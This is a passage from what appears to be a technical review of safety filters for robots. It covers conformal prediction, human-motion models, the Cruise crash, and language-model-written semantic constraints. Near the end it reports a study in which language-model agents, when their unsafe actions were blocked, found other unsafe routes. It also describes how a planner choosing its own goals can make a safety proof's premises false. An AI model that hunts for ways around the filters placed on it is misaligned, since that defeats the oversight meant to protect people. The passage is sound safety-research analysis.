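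They also describe a way to use predictions without weakening the guarantee. The robot plans its long-term path around what the person will probably do, but each short step still has to pass the usual worst-case check. A wrong prediction then makes the robot brake and lose time, but doesn't make it less safe. This is the best use of a predictor when a worst-case check is practical. But it doesn't shrink the worst-case set, so a robot in a crowded space may still get stuck.

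### Predictions that widen after a surprise

Other researchers shrink the set itself. *Safety with Agency* describes safety filters that adjust their operating conditions to how uncertain the robot is about the person. Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy, Fisac and colleagues (2020) developed one such method in *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* and tested it on a quadcopter flying near people.

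Their model assumes that a person usually moves efficiently towards a goal, with

P(u | x, β) ∝ e^(βQ(x, u))

Here u is the person's next movement, x their current state, and Q a score for how well the movement serves the goal. The number β measures how well the model describes this person. At a high β, nearly all the probability goes to the highest-scoring movements, and at β = 0 every movement is equally likely. The value of β is unknown, so the robot keeps a probability distribution over it and updates that distribution with Bayes' rule after each movement.

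Suppose a person can step in five directions. Under a high β, the expected step has a probability of 0.8 and each of the others 0.05. Under β = 0, each has 0.2. If the robot starts out undecided between the two values and the person takes an unexpected step, the probability of the high β falls from 50% to

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.2) = 20%

After a second unexpected step it falls to about 6%, and the prediction spreads out in all directions. This is useful when someone walks around a spill that the robot can't see. The model doesn't account for the spill, but the robot quickly stops relying on its predictions and gives the person more room.

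The prediction widens only after the person has done something surprising. If someone walks predictably for a minute and then lunges at the robot, the prediction is at its narrowest when it should be wide. The method also limits the probability of a collision only under its model of the person, so the limit may not hold if the person behaves in a way the model doesn't allow for.

### A region that holds 95% of the time

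Conformal prediction doesn't require an accurate model of people. It works with any predictor, including a bad one, because it measures the predictor's mistakes on recorded movements and adds a corresponding margin. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann et al., 2023) used it to guide a simulated car through an intersection full of pedestrians.

For each of n recordings, let Rᵢ be the largest distance between the predicted and actual position of the person during the next 0.6 s. Sort these errors from smallest to largest, and let q be the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new encounter, the error R satisfies

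P(R ≤ q) ≥ 1 − δ

provided that the new encounter and the recordings are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent encounters under the same conditions satisfy this.

With 99 recordings and δ = 0.05, q is the 95th smallest error. The new error is equally likely to have any rank among all 100 errors, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, or a higher chance if there are ties.

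Suppose q is 0.30 m and the predictor expects a person to stay at their workbench. The example robot then needs a gap of 0.70 m: 0.35 m for its own motion, 0.30 m for the prediction error and 0.05 m for the measurement error. That is about half the worst-case gap of 1.36 m.

(Lindemann and colleagues calculate a separate region for each future time step and divide δ among the steps. With six steps and δ = 0.05, this requires at least 119 recordings.)

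The smaller gap comes with a much weaker guarantee. A worst-case set contains every movement within the speed limit, but this region may miss the person in 5% of encounters, and there is no limit on how far outside it they might be. The 95% is also an average over people, so if one worker in twenty always darts about, the region could miss that worker every time and still meet its target.

Small error probabilities also add up. An hour contains 6,000 periods of 0.6 s, so with a 5% chance of a miss in each, a robot that is always near someone could have 300 misses an hour. Few of these would lead to a collision, because the person also has to move into the robot's path. But if the designer wanted no more than one miss per million hours, comparable to the upper end of level d, δ would have to be about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Conformal prediction would then need about six billion exchangeable recordings,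 or a million hours of human movement, so for rare injuries it needs about as much data as waiting for them to happen.

Conformal prediction therefore seems better suited to making a robot efficient and considerate than to serving as its only protection.

### When people react to the robot

The exchangeability requirement is also a problem because the recordings show how people moved around a robot that behaved in a certain way. Once the robot has smaller prediction regions, it drives faster and closer to people, who may step back, hesitate or hurry past. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) describes this as a feedback loop in which the machine's actions change what people believe and do, which changes what is safe for the machine.

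Suppose the region with a radius of 0.30 m covered 95% of encounters when the robot kept its distance. The new policy startles people in a fifth of encounters, and those people always jump out of the region. If everyone else moves as before, coverage falls to

0.8 × 0.95 = 76%

More generally, if the probability of any event changes by at most ε between the recordings and actual use, coverage is at least 1 − δ − ε. Here ε is at most 0.2, so coverage is at least 75%. The designer rarely knows ε before trying the new policy. Lindemann and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the robot's actions don't change how pedestrians move.

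Collecting new data under the new policy may not solve the problem. Startled people produce larger errors, so the region grows and the robot keeps its distance again. People then relax, the next recordings support a smaller region, and the robot moves closer. This cycle could repeat indefinitely, with each region calibrated for the previous policy.

A worst-case limit on how fast people move doesn't have this weakness, as long as it also holds for people who are startled. That is a good reason to accept the caution it requires, although people the robot has just frightened are probably the most likely to exceed the limit.

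One partial repair is to adjust the region while the robot is running. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed δ with a value α that changes after every prediction:

α_new = α + γ(δ − e)

Here e is 1 if the person left the region and 0 if they didn't, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. A miss lowers α, which enlarges the next region, while a success shrinks it slightly. With γ = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the share of misses over 1,000 predictions is guaranteed to be within two percentage points of 5%, however people change their behaviour. But the guarantee applies only to the average, and the method can detect that a region was too small only after someone has left it.

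Two studies from 2025 deal with reactions more directly. In *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, Huang, Ji and colleagues plan a path for the robot, simulate how people would respond to it, and measure the prediction errors in that simulation. The robot then plans again, using new prediction regions based on those errors. The method balanced efficiency and consideration for pedestrians well in simulated crowds, but its calibration is based on simulated people and can't be relied on if real people respond differently.

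In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates and Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues instead limit how much a change in the robot's policy can affect people. Before each update, their method enlarges the region by the most that people's paths could shift. For example, if a person's path shifts by at most 0.5 m for every 1 m/s that the robot speeds up, raising the speed by 0.2 m/s adds 0.10 m to the region's radius, making it 0.40 m. After the change, the robot collects new recordings and calibrates again. The paper also gives conditions under which the policy and the regions settle instead of going back and forth.

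This is the more convincing repair, because the guarantee carries over to a policy for which nobody has data yet. The only test so far is a simple simulation of a car and a pedestrian. The method also drops the assumption that people don't react and instead assumes a limit on how strongly they react, which someone would have to measure. People may ignore a robot at 0.8 m/s and jump out of the way at 0.9 m/s, and a limit that allows for this could make the region too large to be useful. The method works best when the robot's behaviour changes in small steps, which is hard to ensure if its planner can switch to a new goal at any moment.

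## Does the guarantee survive when the planner chooses the goal?

Suppose a household robot's only instruction is to keep the house tidy, and a language model plans what to do. The robot might carry laundry upstairs and then stack plates next to someone who is cooking. The safety filter checks both jobs in the same way, because its proof covers every action the planner could propose, whatever the goal.

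The main strength of a safety filter is that it does not depend on the planner's goal. Nath and colleagues assume nothing about how their planner works, and Bajcsy and Fisac describe filters as a way to make any task policy safe. Even if a planner's goal were to hit someone, a filter that enforces speed and separation monitoring would stop the arm before it reached them.

However, the proof has premises about the robot and its surroundings, and the robot can change some of these. For the example robot, the theorem looks roughly like this:

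For every planner: if b ≥ 2 m/s², T ≤ 0.1 s, v_h ≤ 1.6 m/s and the robot stays within the shape B, then x(t) ∉ F for all t ≥ 0

Here b is the braking rate, T the reaction time, v_h the speed of anyone nearby, and B the shape the filter uses for the robot's body. As before, x(t) is the state and F is the failure set.

The theorem is true for every planner, but it no longer applies to a robot if the planner makes one of the premises false. The guarantee therefore holds whatever the goal, as long as the planner's choices don't change the quantities that the proof treats as fixed. A robot with a fixed factory job normally meets this condition, because an engineer settles the load, the tool and the floor before calculating the safety distance. A planner that chooses its own goals might change all three several times an hour.

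A chosen goal can defeat the guarantee in at least six ways. Some make a premise false, while others cause harm even though every premise is still true.

### Heavier loads and longer tools

The most direct way is to change the robot itself. Suppose the household robot decides to fetch a crate of bottled water that weighs as much as it does. If its motors can only brake with a certain force, its braking rate falls from 2 to 1 m/s². (If the grip of the tyres sets the limit, the extra weight also improves the grip, so the loss is smaller.) At 1 m/s, the robot needs a gap, in metres, of

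0.31 + 2.1/b

The 0.31 m allows for reaction time and measurement error, and the other term is the distance the robot and the person travel while the robot brakes. The crate therefore raises the gap from 1.36 m to 2.41 m.

Omron's *i4L Robots with EtherCAT User's Manual* warns that a robot's stopping times and distances depend on speed, load and how far the arm extends, and gives values for 33%, 66% and 100% of the maximum load of 5 kg. Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance at Emergency Stop* presents its data in a similar way. An engineer who installs an arm for one job can look up the right value once, but a planner that picks up whatever it finds needs a value for each new load.

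A research prototype may have only one value for its stopping time. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) uses a stopping time of 0.43 s and a reaction time of 0.1 s, and calculates that a person walks 0.85 m in the combined 0.53 s. If a load doubled the stopping time, the person would walk 1.54 m.

Tools cause a different problem. If the robot picks up a broom and holds it so that it extends 0.5 m in front, the robot needs a gap of 1.86 m. A filter that ignored the broom would start to brake at 1.36 m, and the broom would hit an approaching person at 0.49 m/s. A swinging tool is worse because its end moves faster than the gripper. If an arm turns at the shoulder and its gripper, 0.8 m out, moves at 1 m/s, the end of a 0.5 m tool moves at 1.6 m/s.

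The guarantee in *CSymPlan* (2026), a certified planning method for robot arms, depends on a safety margin that the designer chooses. The proof concerns the position of a single point at the end of the arm, so the margin has to be large enough to cover the gripper and tool. If the planner later has the arm pick up something longer, the margin is too small.

Tools also affect power and force limiting. If the robot picked up a kitchen knife and SARA shield kept using its limit for a blunt tool, it would allow about 25 times too much energy for a trapped hand.

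### Unfamiliar places and rearranged rooms

A planner can also take the robot outside its operating conditions. Suppose a warehouse robot assigned to keep the aisles clear follows a trail of packaging to the loading bay, where a ramp slopes down at 5°. Gravity reduces its braking rate by 0.86 m/s² on the way down, so it needs a gap of 2.14 m, or more if the ramp is wet.

*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) notes that heat, load, surface, wear and dirty sensors all change the required separation while a robot is in use. In its worked example, the braking rate drops to 1.2 m/s², the reaction time grows by 60 ms and the measurement uncertainty grows by 10 cm. The required separation rises from about 1.90 m to 2.86 m, with weaker braking accounting for 0.70 m of the increase. A person standing 2 m away was at a safe distance before the change and is now 0.86 m too close.

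Some machines can't easily leave their operating conditions. Bajcsy and Fisac mention aircraft collision avoidance, where the analysis assumes limits on each aircraft's thrust and angle of attack. Those limits mostly come from the aircraft's design, so they hold wherever it flies. The warehouse robot's limits come from the building and may not hold if it drives outside. It may also meet people there whom the industrial standards don't cover, such as visitors with small children.

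The robot can also leave its operating conditions by rearranging the room, even if it stays in place. Thumm and colleagues assume that SARA shield's map of the surfaces a hand could get caught against doesn't change over time. If the planner has the robot push a steel trolley up to the workbench, the arm can trap a hand against the trolley, but SARA shield would treat the contact as free. With an edged tool, it would then allow almost 19 times too much energy.

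### How people respond

The proof covers any number of people, as long as none of them moves faster than 1.6 m/s. But the goal affects how many people come near the robot, and the more people come near, the more often one of them will exceed that speed.

Suppose one person in 10,000 approaches the robot too fast. A robot that restocks shelves and meets two people an hour will encounter a fast approach about once in 5,000 hours. If its planner chooses to hand out lunch instead, and the robot meets 200 people an hour, it will encounter one about every 50 hours, even though its movements and brakes haven't changed. The goal also affects who approaches. A robot that hands out sweets will attract children, who tend to run.

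Other goals can startle people. If a robot chooses to vacuum close behind someone wearing headphones, that person may suddenly notice it and jump in any direction, including towards it.

People can also get hurt by acting on what a system gives them. In an example from Bajcsy and Fisac, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food, the chatbot recommends using a bowl without specifying what kind, and the child puts a metal bowl in the microwave. A kitchen robot that handed over the metal bowl could cause the same accident. A collision filter would not intervene, because the robot hands over the bowl gently and nobody moves too fast.

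### Harm without a collision

Suppose the household robot is carrying a laundry basket upstairs, but people keep using the stairs, so the filter keeps stopping it. The planner has it leave the basket on a step and start another job. Ten minutes later, someone trips over the basket.

In this case, the theorem's premises and conclusion were all true. The failure set contains only contact between the robot and a person, and no such contact occurred. The filter may have contributed to the accident by keeping the robot from getting past, after which the planner gave up on the stairs. A designer could add baskets on stairs to the failure set, but this would be a semantic constraint, requiring the filter to recognise both the basket and the stairs.

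### When stopping is dangerous

In the proof for SARA shield, a stopped arm counts as safe, but whether a stop is safe depends on what the robot is doing. If an arm stops while pouring from a kettle, the kettle will keep pouring.

The problem is more serious if the robot is supporting a person. Suppose it decides to help someone up from an armchair, and halfway through, the filter stops the arm because a second person walks past. The robot stays stable, unlike a humanoid that falls over when it stops, but the first person is stuck with bent knees and most of their weight on the robot. If they can't hold that position, they will fall, even though the robot followed its failsafe trajectory correctly.

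Sixth and last, when the filter blocks an action, the planner may look for another way to reach the same goal, one the filter may not cover.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the crash for Cruise, and its report includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

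A human driver hit the woman first and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The car started to brake a quarter of a second before it reached her, and hit her at 8.3 m/s. It stopped 1.78 s later. Less than 0.1 s later, it set off again and dragged her for about 6 m at up to 3.4 m/s. It made its final stop after its software detected that one wheel was turning differently from the others.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains why the car moved. After a collision, the software decided whether to stay put or pull over, depending on what the car had hit, where the impact was on the car and how severe it seemed. In this case, it mistook a frontal impact for a side impact and chose to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place. One of its cameras had a view of the woman's legs the whole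 time. The software briefly detected them but didn't identify them as part of a person.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The car's components worked as designed, but the design was inadequate for this situation. Cruise said its own analysis was consistent with Exponent's account of the causes.

Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid the first impact, but Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that it could have stopped in time by braking the moment the woman landed in its lane. The second movement is harder to defend, because even Exponent writes that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

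The car was trying to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Koopman notes that this only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily the stop with the lowest risk. Remote staff connected to the car within 5 s of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that after a collision a car should wait briefly for remote staff to help, and shouldn't move until it is clear where every vulnerable person is, including anyone underneath.

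The theory of failsafe trajectories similarly implies that a stopped robot is safe only while it stays put, and must pass a new check before it moves again. With a person under the car, that check would have failed, provided the software had detected her there. A filter that treats space as occupied until the sensors confirm it is clear would also have kept the car still, since its sensors had a poor view of the area beneath it. To drive at all with such a filter, the car would need to confirm once that this area was clear, then discard that confirmation after any impact.

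Testing would probably not have revealed the problem. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 to 100 million miles, and its cars had driven a little over 5 million. Even at a rate of one every 10 million miles, there was a 61% chance of driving that far without such a collision.

The Cruise crash is only indirect evidence about indoor robots whose planners choose their own goals. A car is much heavier and faster than these robots, and it blocks traffic when it stops, so its designers have a reason to get it moving again. Koopman suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have influenced Cruise's choices. An arm at a workbench can usually stay where it is until someone comes. The Cruise car also picked from a few programmed responses, whereas a language model can invent new goals.

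Still, an indoor robot can end up in the same position. Suppose a warehouse robot knocks someone down and stops in an aisle that doubles as an escape route. If the planner's goal is to keep aisles clear, it has a reason to move the robot, and whether this is safe depends on whether the robot has correctly located the person on the floor. A planner with more goals to choose from will have more reasons to start moving again after a stop.

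### Can a larger model or narrower permissions solve this?

One could argue that these cases show only that the model was too small or the planner had too much freedom. Engineers can add the load, the tool and the ramp to the model, or forbid the planner to lift heavy objects or leave the building. Cruise did something similar when it recalled the software in all 950 of its cars and said that, with the update, the car would have stayed where it was after the first stop. That solves this case, but a car that has stopped on a railway crossing needs to move.

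For loads and tools, the reply is largely right. The simplest solution is to assume the worst at all times, but this takes up a lot of space:

| What the filter allows for | Gap needed at 1 m/s | Highest safe speed at 1.36 m |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 1.36 m | 1.00 m/s |
| Tool held 0.5 m forward | 1.86 m | 0.62 m/s |
| Ramp of 5° | 2.14 m | 0.65 m/s |
| Load that halves braking | 2.41 m | 0.58 m/s |
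| Load and tool | 2.91 m | 0.35 m/s |
| Load, tool and people moving at 3 m/s | 4.45 m | 0.16 m/s |

Under the assumptions in the last row, the robot needs 62 m² of clear floor to run at full speed, which few living rooms have. In an ordinary room with people in it, the robot would move slowly all day, usually while carrying nothing.

It is better to adjust the model to the robot's actual load. In *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (2020), a simulated robot makes exploratory movements to learn about its load, then carries it past obstacles. The tests covered 250 problems with different masses and centres of mass. *Serving Time* (Brei, Michaux and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner for arms that carry loose objects, like a waiter with a tray. The planner over-approximates the forces on the object, allowing for uncertainty about the arm, the object and the friction between them,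 and finds movements that are provably safe for that whole range.

However, the filter should use the lowest braking rate that fits the measurements, rather than its best estimate. Until it has measurements, it should assume the heaviest permitted load. *Safe Adaptation with Multiplicative Uncertainties Using Robust Safe Set Algorithm* (2019) compared several controllers on a simulated arm, and reports that when a controller uses estimates directly, its safety depends on their accuracy. If the example robot estimates that it can brake at 1.5 m/s² but the true rate is 1.2 m/s², it keeps a gap of 1.71 m when it needs 2.06 m.

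Permissions are even simpler. They could limit the planner to objects whose weight and shape are on an approved list, and to rooms where someone has checked the floor. The robot then has to leave an unfamiliar parcel where it is, and the packaging stays in the loading bay. This seems a minor restriction in a warehouse, where most items already have a barcode and a known weight. It would be more of a nuisance in a house, because people buy new things every week and don't want to weigh them all.

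How other people respond is harder to deal with. A designer can raise the assumed speed to 3 m/s, but nobody can list in advance every goal that might attract or frighten people. One useful permission would let the robot move only while fewer than a certain number of people are near it. When handing out lunch, it would then stand still for most of the hour, which probably suits that task. This doesn't help when a single person is startled, because the guarantee still depends on an assumed speed that the robot's own behaviour can cause people to exceed.

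In the laundry basket example, a rule could allow the planner to put things down only on approved surfaces, such as tables and shelves. This excludes the stairs, the hallway and anywhere else people walk, without a separate rule for each kind of accident. If every surface is full, the robot has to keep holding the basket. The rule also doesn't prevent every hazard on an approved surface, such as a hot pan left within a toddler's reach.

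Helping someone stand up needs a different failsafe trajectory, in which the robot lowers the person back into the chair before it stops. Because the robot would still be moving while others walk past, it would have to move gently enough not to hurt them. If the arm and the person it is holding have an effective mass of 75 kg, the limit of 0.49 J for blunt contact with a hand allows a speed of 0.11 m/s. Lowering someone by 40 cm would then take about 3.5 s, which seems acceptable. The proof would also have to show that the motors keep working throughout, that the chair is still there, and that the robot's grip doesn't hurt the person. Such a proof is realistic for a machine designed to help people up, but not for a general household robot that has just chosen this goal itself, so a general household robot should not have permission to lift people.

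Planners that look for other routes are the hardest case, and the evidence so far comes from software. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of agents based on language models. In one study, researchers blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents that carry out transactions with software tools. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues stress that this single-study result needs replication. The exact figure probably doesn't carry over to robots, but the result shows that the share of blocked actions is a poor measure of whether whole tasks are safe. If each unsafe attempt has a 6% chance of getting past a filter, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts gets past it is 46%.

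A proven collision filter doesn't have that weakness, because it blocks every unsafe movement within its scope, however many times the planner tries. But permissions of any kind reduce the number of tasks the robot completes. If a job has ten steps and each has a 95% chance of being allowed, the robot will finish only about 60% of such jobs. A job that stalls halfway can also be more dangerous than one that never started. For example, a robot might carry a heavy crate to the top of the stairs and then not be allowed into the room. It would help to check the permissions for the whole job before the robot picks anything up.

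Permissions work best when they limit how the planner can change the quantities in the proof, rather than which goals it can have. There are endless possible goals, but a proof has a limited number of premises, so a designer can check each one for ways the robot could make it false. Such limits keep the proof independent of the goal. They wouldn't have prevented the accident with the laundry basket, because the proof has no premise about stairs.

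## Can harms other than collision be written into the safe set?

A designer can add harms such as a person tripping over a laundry basket to the failure set, and the theory of safety filters still works because it applies to any set of states. The hard part is describing the harm in a form that a computer can check. "Never leave things where people walk" is a semantic constraint, which has to be translated into a condition such as a region of space or a speed limit before a filter can use it.

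*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a report on Google DeepMind's robot models, calls the constraints needed to prevent harms other than collision "innumerable", so nobody can write them all down in advance. Instead, researchers have used language models to write constraints for each scene, or trained neural networks to recognise harm in camera images.

### A cup of water above a laptop

A collision filter lets a robot arm carry a cup of water over a laptop, since nothing touches anything. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, describe a filter that prevents this. It works in four steps:

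1. Software combines 50 to 200 images from a depth camera into a 3D map, separates the map into objects, and gives each object the best-matching name from a fixed list. One cloud of points gets the label "laptop".
2. A language model, GPT-4o, judges whether it is unsafe to hold a cup of water above the laptop, under it, around it and so on, for 12 spatial relations. The program asks each question several times and takes the majority answer. Here the result is the pair (laptop, above).
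3. The program copies the laptop's points, moves the copy up until it is out of the arm's reach, and fits a smooth shape to both sets of points. This gives a column of forbidden space over the laptop.
4. A control barrier function keeps the gripper out of the column.

The smooth shape is a superquadric, which can look like anything from an egg to a box with rounded corners. A simple one has the formula

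g = (x/a)⁴ + (y/b)⁴ + (z/c)⁴

where x, y and z give the gripper's position relative to the centre of the column, and a, b and c are half the column's width, depth and height. Inside the column g is less than 1, so the barrier function is h = g − 1.

If the laptop is 34 cm wide, so that a = 0.17 m, and the gripper is level with the column's centre and 25 cm to one side of it, then h = 3.68. In one of Brunke and colleagues' demonstrations, the filter required ḣ ≥ −h², which here limits the gripper's approach speed to 18 cm/s, falling to about 2 cm/s when it is 3 cm from the edge. If the language model marks an object as needing caution, the filter uses h²/4 instead of h², which cuts both speeds to a quarter.

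The column has to be wider than the laptop. If a and b are exactly half the laptop's width and depth, g is 2 at the laptop's corners, so the filter would treat a cup above a corner as safe. Making a and b about 19% larger fixes this at the height of the column's centre. The column must also be larger to allow for the size of the cup, because the constraint applies to a single point on the gripper.

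Water can also spill if the arm tilts the cup. The language model determines whether the held object has to stay upright, but the filter penalizes tilting rather than forbidding it, because another strict limit could leave no permitted action. The gripper turned much more slowly with a cup of water than with a dry sponge, but because tilting is still permitted, the formal guarantee doesn't cover spills from tilting.

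In the hardware tests, a person steered a real arm by remote control five times for each combination of scene and held object. For six of the eight combinations, the table gives the average share of time the arm spent violating a constraint.

| Held object | Scene | No filter | Collision filter | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry sponge | books | 11.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Cup of water | books | 70.4% | 65.0% | 0% |
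| Cup of water | laptop, books | 59.4% | 41.9% | 0% |
| Lit candle | laptop, books | 65.2% | 51.3% | 0% |
| Lit candle | balloons, paper towel | 50.3% | 49.9% | 0% |
| Knife | balloons, paper towel | 49.1% | 30.9% | 0% |

The filter also worked with trained policies in a real kitchen, where it stopped a robot arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a pressurised spray can on a stove.

These are good results, but the test counted only the semantic constraints that the system had written for itself. If the language model had left out a hazard, the arm could have run into it and still scored 0%. The test shows that the arm satisfies the listed constraints, as the theory of barrier functions predicts, but it gives little evidence about whether the list is complete.

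### Instructions to a mobile robot

People can also state the constraints themselves. *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) describes a wheeled robot whose filter takes instructions such as "be extra careful near stairs". GPT-4o translates each instruction into a form with fields for the object, the distance to keep and the highest speed. Cameras locate the object, and the failure set contains the states in which the robot is too close to it, moving too fast, or both.

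Tests in simulated homes and gardens compared this language-conditioned filter with one that only avoids collisions. Adding up the reported categories gives 110 runs for each filter. The robot broke its instructions in 75 runs with the collision filter and in 3 with the language-conditioned one. When the instructions were vague, the robot with the language-conditioned filter broke no rules but reached its goal in only 60% of runs. In a real office, a robot told not to go under a standing desk went around it with the language-conditioned filter, but tried the short cut underneath with the collision filter.

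The comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect, because the route planner also knew about the forbidden areas. The simulated sensors were also perfect. The filter tries 50 random sequences of movements at a time and looks only a short way ahead, and Feng and colleagues say that this doesn't formally guarantee lasting safety.

The translation step is encouraging, though. GPT-4o filled in the form correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked the user to clarify in the other 8. Asking takes a few seconds, whereas a wrong guess would have put the wrong failure set into the filter. The 60 attempts were five repeats of 12 instructions, so they provide little evidence about unusual requests.

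### Spills and other harms without a clear shape

Some harms are easy to recognize but hard to define. Suppose a robot arm has to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling any. The camera can't show how the sweets lie inside the bag, and nobody has a good formula for how they slide out. But anyone can tell from a photograph whether there are sweets on the table.

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, use such labels to define the failure set. They first train a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how an action will change it. A second network learns from the labelled images to score each latent state, with negative scores for spills. They then apply Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to the latent states:

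V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max_u V(z′) }

Here z is the latent state, ℓ(z) its score, u the robot's action, and z′ the next state that the world model predicts. The formula has the same structure as the one for collisions, but it doesn't include the person, so the robot no longer has an opponent. Another network learns V by training inside the world model, so the robot doesn't have to spill more sweets.

The value function is useful because a spill becomes unavoidable before it is visible. In a simulated task, a robot had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. In one failure, the method flagged the state as unsafe at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and they had fallen by step 28. Over 50 runs, a block fell 36% of the time without the filter and 20% of the time with it.

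Nakamura and colleagues tested the filter on a real arm, using a policy they had deliberately trained to lift a bag of Skittles by its closed end. The arm spilled some in 73.4% of 15 runs without the filter and 26.4% with it, and three of the four spills with the filter were a single sweet. With so few runs, the true rate with the filter could be anywhere from about 8% to 55%.

Changing the bag's colour did not affect the filter's performance, but the filter failed to prevent spills from two of the three kinds of M&M's bag. Those bags are stiffer, and the world model had learned only how a Skittles bag behaves. Nakamura and colleagues write that their implementation has no formal assurances, because the world model, the failure scores and the value function can each be wrong. Even a perfect solution would keep the robot out of only those states that the world model represents as failures.

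### One filter for many instructions

Nakamura and colleagues' filter covers one kind of harm and must be retrained to cover another. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) give the network an instruction along with the camera images, so that it assigns different values to the same scene for "avoid the milk box" and "avoid the wine bottle". They tested this filter in simulation on 50 scenes per task, with a controller that ignored the instruction.

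| Task | Measure | No filter | Filter with exact positions | Filter with cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a block to a goal | collisions | 76% | 46% | 46% |
| Move a block to a goal | task success | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Wipe a table | collisions | 84% | 48% | 72% |
| Wipe a table | dirt wiped | 62% | 9% | 6% |

The trade-off is poor for table wiping with cameras, because the robot still hits the forbidden object in most runs and hardly cleans anything. The filter does respond to the wording. In separate tests of the block task with two objects in the scene, the robot hit the object it was told to avoid 26% of the time and touched the other 74% of the time. With objects that were not in the filter's training data, the collision rate rose to 52%.

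The method did better at controlling the order in which a robot stacked three blocks. On its own, the controller always reached for the wrong block first. With the filter, using cameras, the robot followed the right order in 80% of runs. But Tabbara and colleagues say the filter does not guarantee the robot will obey the instruction.

*CrossSafe* (2026) extends learned filters by training a single safety value function for several robot bodies instead of one for each.

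### Safety as meeting a person's needs

All of these filters start from a particular harm, whereas Bajcsy and Fisac start from the person and define safety as the continued satisfaction of the person's critical needs. They distinguish these needs from values, such as liking a tidy kitchen, which go into the objective that the machine tries to maximise. The machine can therefore trade tidiness against speed. A need, such as not being electrocuted, is a constraint, so no gain in tidiness can justify violating it.

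They then describe the interaction as a game whose state combines the state of the world, the machine's internal state, and the person's internal state, including their beliefs and intentions. Suppose a robot carries a hot pan behind someone who is chopping vegetables. If the person doesn't know the pan is there, they may step back into it. If the robot speaks and the person hears it, they probably won't. The positions are the same either way, so a filter that tracks only positions can't distinguish the two cases and wouldn't prompt the robot to speak.

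As in the collision game, the machine has to be safe against the worst that the person might do. The set of human actions it considers can depend on what the person seems to know. For example, a designer might assume that nobody will grab a pan they know is hot. The machine can then be less cautious once the person has been warned, but it may fail to keep them safe if they didn't hear the warning.

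The filter works like the ones for collisions, but the action it checks could be a sentence or an online purchase as well as a movement. A monitor predicts whether a fallback policy could still prevent harm after a proposed action, and if not, the filter replaces the action. Bajcsy and Fisac proved that if the monitor is accurate and approves the starting state, the machine will never enter its failure set, whatever its task policy proposes and whatever the person does within the assumed limits.

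The theorem applies to the *inferred* failure set, the states in which the machine assesses that harm may have occurred. Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish this from the true failure set, which the machine usually can't observe. A machine that never detects harm would satisfy the theorem. The Cruise car came close to this. Its software had not identified anyone underneath, so nothing in its inferred state ruled out driving on.

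Another weakness of their formula for computing the ideal filter is that it averages over what the machine might observe next. If a state has a 90% chance of leading to a margin of +1 and a 10% chance of −1, the average is +0.8, and the filter allows an action that leads to failure one time in ten. Using the worst observation instead would fix this but would make the filter more cautious.

Bajcsy and Fisac list four sources for the failure set, and later work has built versions of some of them:

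- **Rules from designers or society:** ordinary collision filters already use these.
- **Common sense:** Brunke and colleagues get it from a language model.
- **Direct instructions from a person:** Feng and colleagues and Tabbara and colleagues use these.
- **Needs that a machine infers from someone's behaviour:** none of the four filters described above attempts this.

Nakamura and colleagues, including Bajcsy, have also built the filter over latent states. None of the four filters represents what a person believes, and none plays against a simulated person who might do the worst thing possible. Those two features would help most with the hot pan. For the foreseeable future, Bajcsy and Fisac expect only statistical assurances, rather than proofs that harm is impossible if the assumptions hold.

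### How the constraint writer limits the guarantee

A barrier function guarantees that the robot stays in the set it was given. If a language model wrote the constraints that define the set, the guarantee that matters to the person is only as good as the language model's list. For a single hazard,

P(harm) ≥ m × q

where m is the probability that the constraint is missing, and q is the probability that the robot causes the harm when it is missing. The barrier function doesn't appear in the formula, because no amount of mathematics in the filter can enforce a constraint that isn't there.

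Brunke and colleagues measured m. They compared GPT-4o's constraints with a reference list of more than 50, and it found 99% of them when the program asked about one pair of objects at a time. When the program asked for all the constraints at once, it found only 78%. Even at 99%, a kitchen that needs 20 constraints has an 18% chance of missing at least one, assuming that the misses are independent:

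1 − 0.99²⁰ = 0.18

The true figure may be worse. The researchers adjusted their prompt until it reached the accuracy they wanted on this dataset, so new scenes are likely to be harder. Even a perfect score on 50 constraints would be compatible with a miss rate of nearly 6%, which would raise the chance of a gap in the kitchen's list to about 70%.

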